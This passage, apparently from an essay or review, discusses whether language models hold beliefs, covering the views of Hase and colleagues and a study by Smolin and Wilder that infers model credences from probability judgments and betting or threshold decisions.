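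However, people and models have their errors corrected differently. A person who misjudges the height of a step will trip, even if everyone around her made the same mistake. Pretraining penalises a model for repeating the knuckle myth only where the text says something else. Krestnikov's experiments, in which consistent errors removed the preference for true solutions, are consistent with this. Levinstein and Herrmann are probably right that a base model could have states that track the truth on most subjects. But on common misconceptions, predicting the text accurately often means predicting false claims, so training for truthfulness would have to make the difference there.

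Hase and colleagues accept that RLHF encourages true and consistent answers to some extent. But they conclude that nobody knows how far this gives a model beliefs of its own, and how far the model continues to simulate the people who wrote its pretraining text. They describe two alternatives to the view that a model has its own beliefs. The model may be a simulator of agents, in which case beliefs belong only to the characters it portrays, much as in Joshi and colleagues' account of personas. Or it may be a kind of database, in which case the people who built it are to blame for any contradictions.

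Uncertainty about whether a model has credences of its own makes it harder to explain why a correction fails. If a developer corrects a model's answer about the UK prime minister's address and its answers to related questions don't change, the editing method may be poor, the model may be bad at keeping its beliefs consistent, or it may never have had a single set of beliefs to update.

Hase and colleagues also doubt that current training teaches a model to revise beliefs at all. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text and RLHF uses a fixed set of human labels, so neither requires the model to take in new information about a changing world. However, they mention one contrary finding, that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved informative than from noisy ones.

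### Whether beliefs predict what models do

Interpretationist philosophers think that a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a test, without taking a position on whether it is the right account of belief. They asked whether a single number, representing a degree of belief, can predict a model's responses to many different prompts about the same case.

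The study tested nine language models on 500 cases from each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, and predicted the results of social science experiments. They also read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolves among them, and judged whether a certain player was one. For each case, the models responded to 16 prompts. In three, they had to say how likely something was, and in the other thirteen they had to make a decision.

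For some decisions, Smolin and Wilder stated the stakes explicitly, in three equivalent ways. They told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%, or that missing a case was twice as bad as a needless screening, or that a bet would gain two points if the patient had the disease and lose one if not. A consistent decision-maker would say yes to all three if its credence was above one third. Other versions set the cut-off at 20%, 10% and 5%.

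They then fitted a simple model in which the probability of choosing an action depends on the degree of belief $z$:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act}\mid z)}{1-P(\text{act}\mid z)}=\alpha+\beta\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The action becomes more likely than not when the log odds of $z$ exceed $-\alpha/\beta$. After fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on some cases, they inferred $z$ for new cases from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the answers to the likelihood questions.

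For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80–95% of pairs of responses correctly and explained 60–90% of the variation. They remained accurate even when the fitted values came from other areas and other ways of describing the stakes. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions.

Bets and cut-offs of this kind avoid the problem that sharpening causes for the assent measure. Suppose a model's credence that a patient has kidney disease is 0.15. Asked whether the patient has the disease, a model that gives its best guess will almost always say "no", and the assent measure will put its credence near zero. But the same model should recommend screening at cut-offs of 5% and 10% and advise against it at 20% and 33.3%, so its decisions place the credence between 10% and 20%. If training then multiplied the log odds of every decision by six, $\alpha$ and $\beta$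 would both be six times as large and their ratio would stay the same. The switch would be more abrupt but happen at the same credence.

The method could also settle the earlier example. A bet that gains one point if "yes" is correct and loses four otherwise is worth taking only if the model's credence in "yes" is above 0.8. The model should accept the bet if its credence really rose to 0.99 and decline it if its credence is still 0.7.

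Asking the best models directly for a single probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other responses together. Weaker models were less consistent and often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that did not mention betting. These differences had largely disappeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

None of this isolates the effect of post-training. Smolin and Wilder do not compare base models with chat models, and they use "base model" to mean a model's weights, as opposed to one conversation with it. They mainly compare more capable models with less capable ones, which differ in size, data and pretraining as well as in post-training. A model without post-training might do equally well if given a few worked examples of the format.

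Consistency also has several possible explanations. A hospital risk calculator connected to a consistent set of cut-offs would pass the test, and so would a model that simulated one sensible doctor throughout. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. Their prompts also supplied the relevant facts. Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with false documents suggests that what a model learned in training may guide its decisions less reliably.

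Even when a model acts on a credence, that credence may not belong to the model as a whole. In another experiment with DeepSeek V3.2 and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, Smolin and Wilder generated five separate chains of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, then asked for a probability five times after each chain. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the chains. Evidence from a different chain still helped to predict a model's decisions, but evidence from the same chain generally helped more. The weights seem to give all conversations a shared starting point, from which each reaches its own credence.
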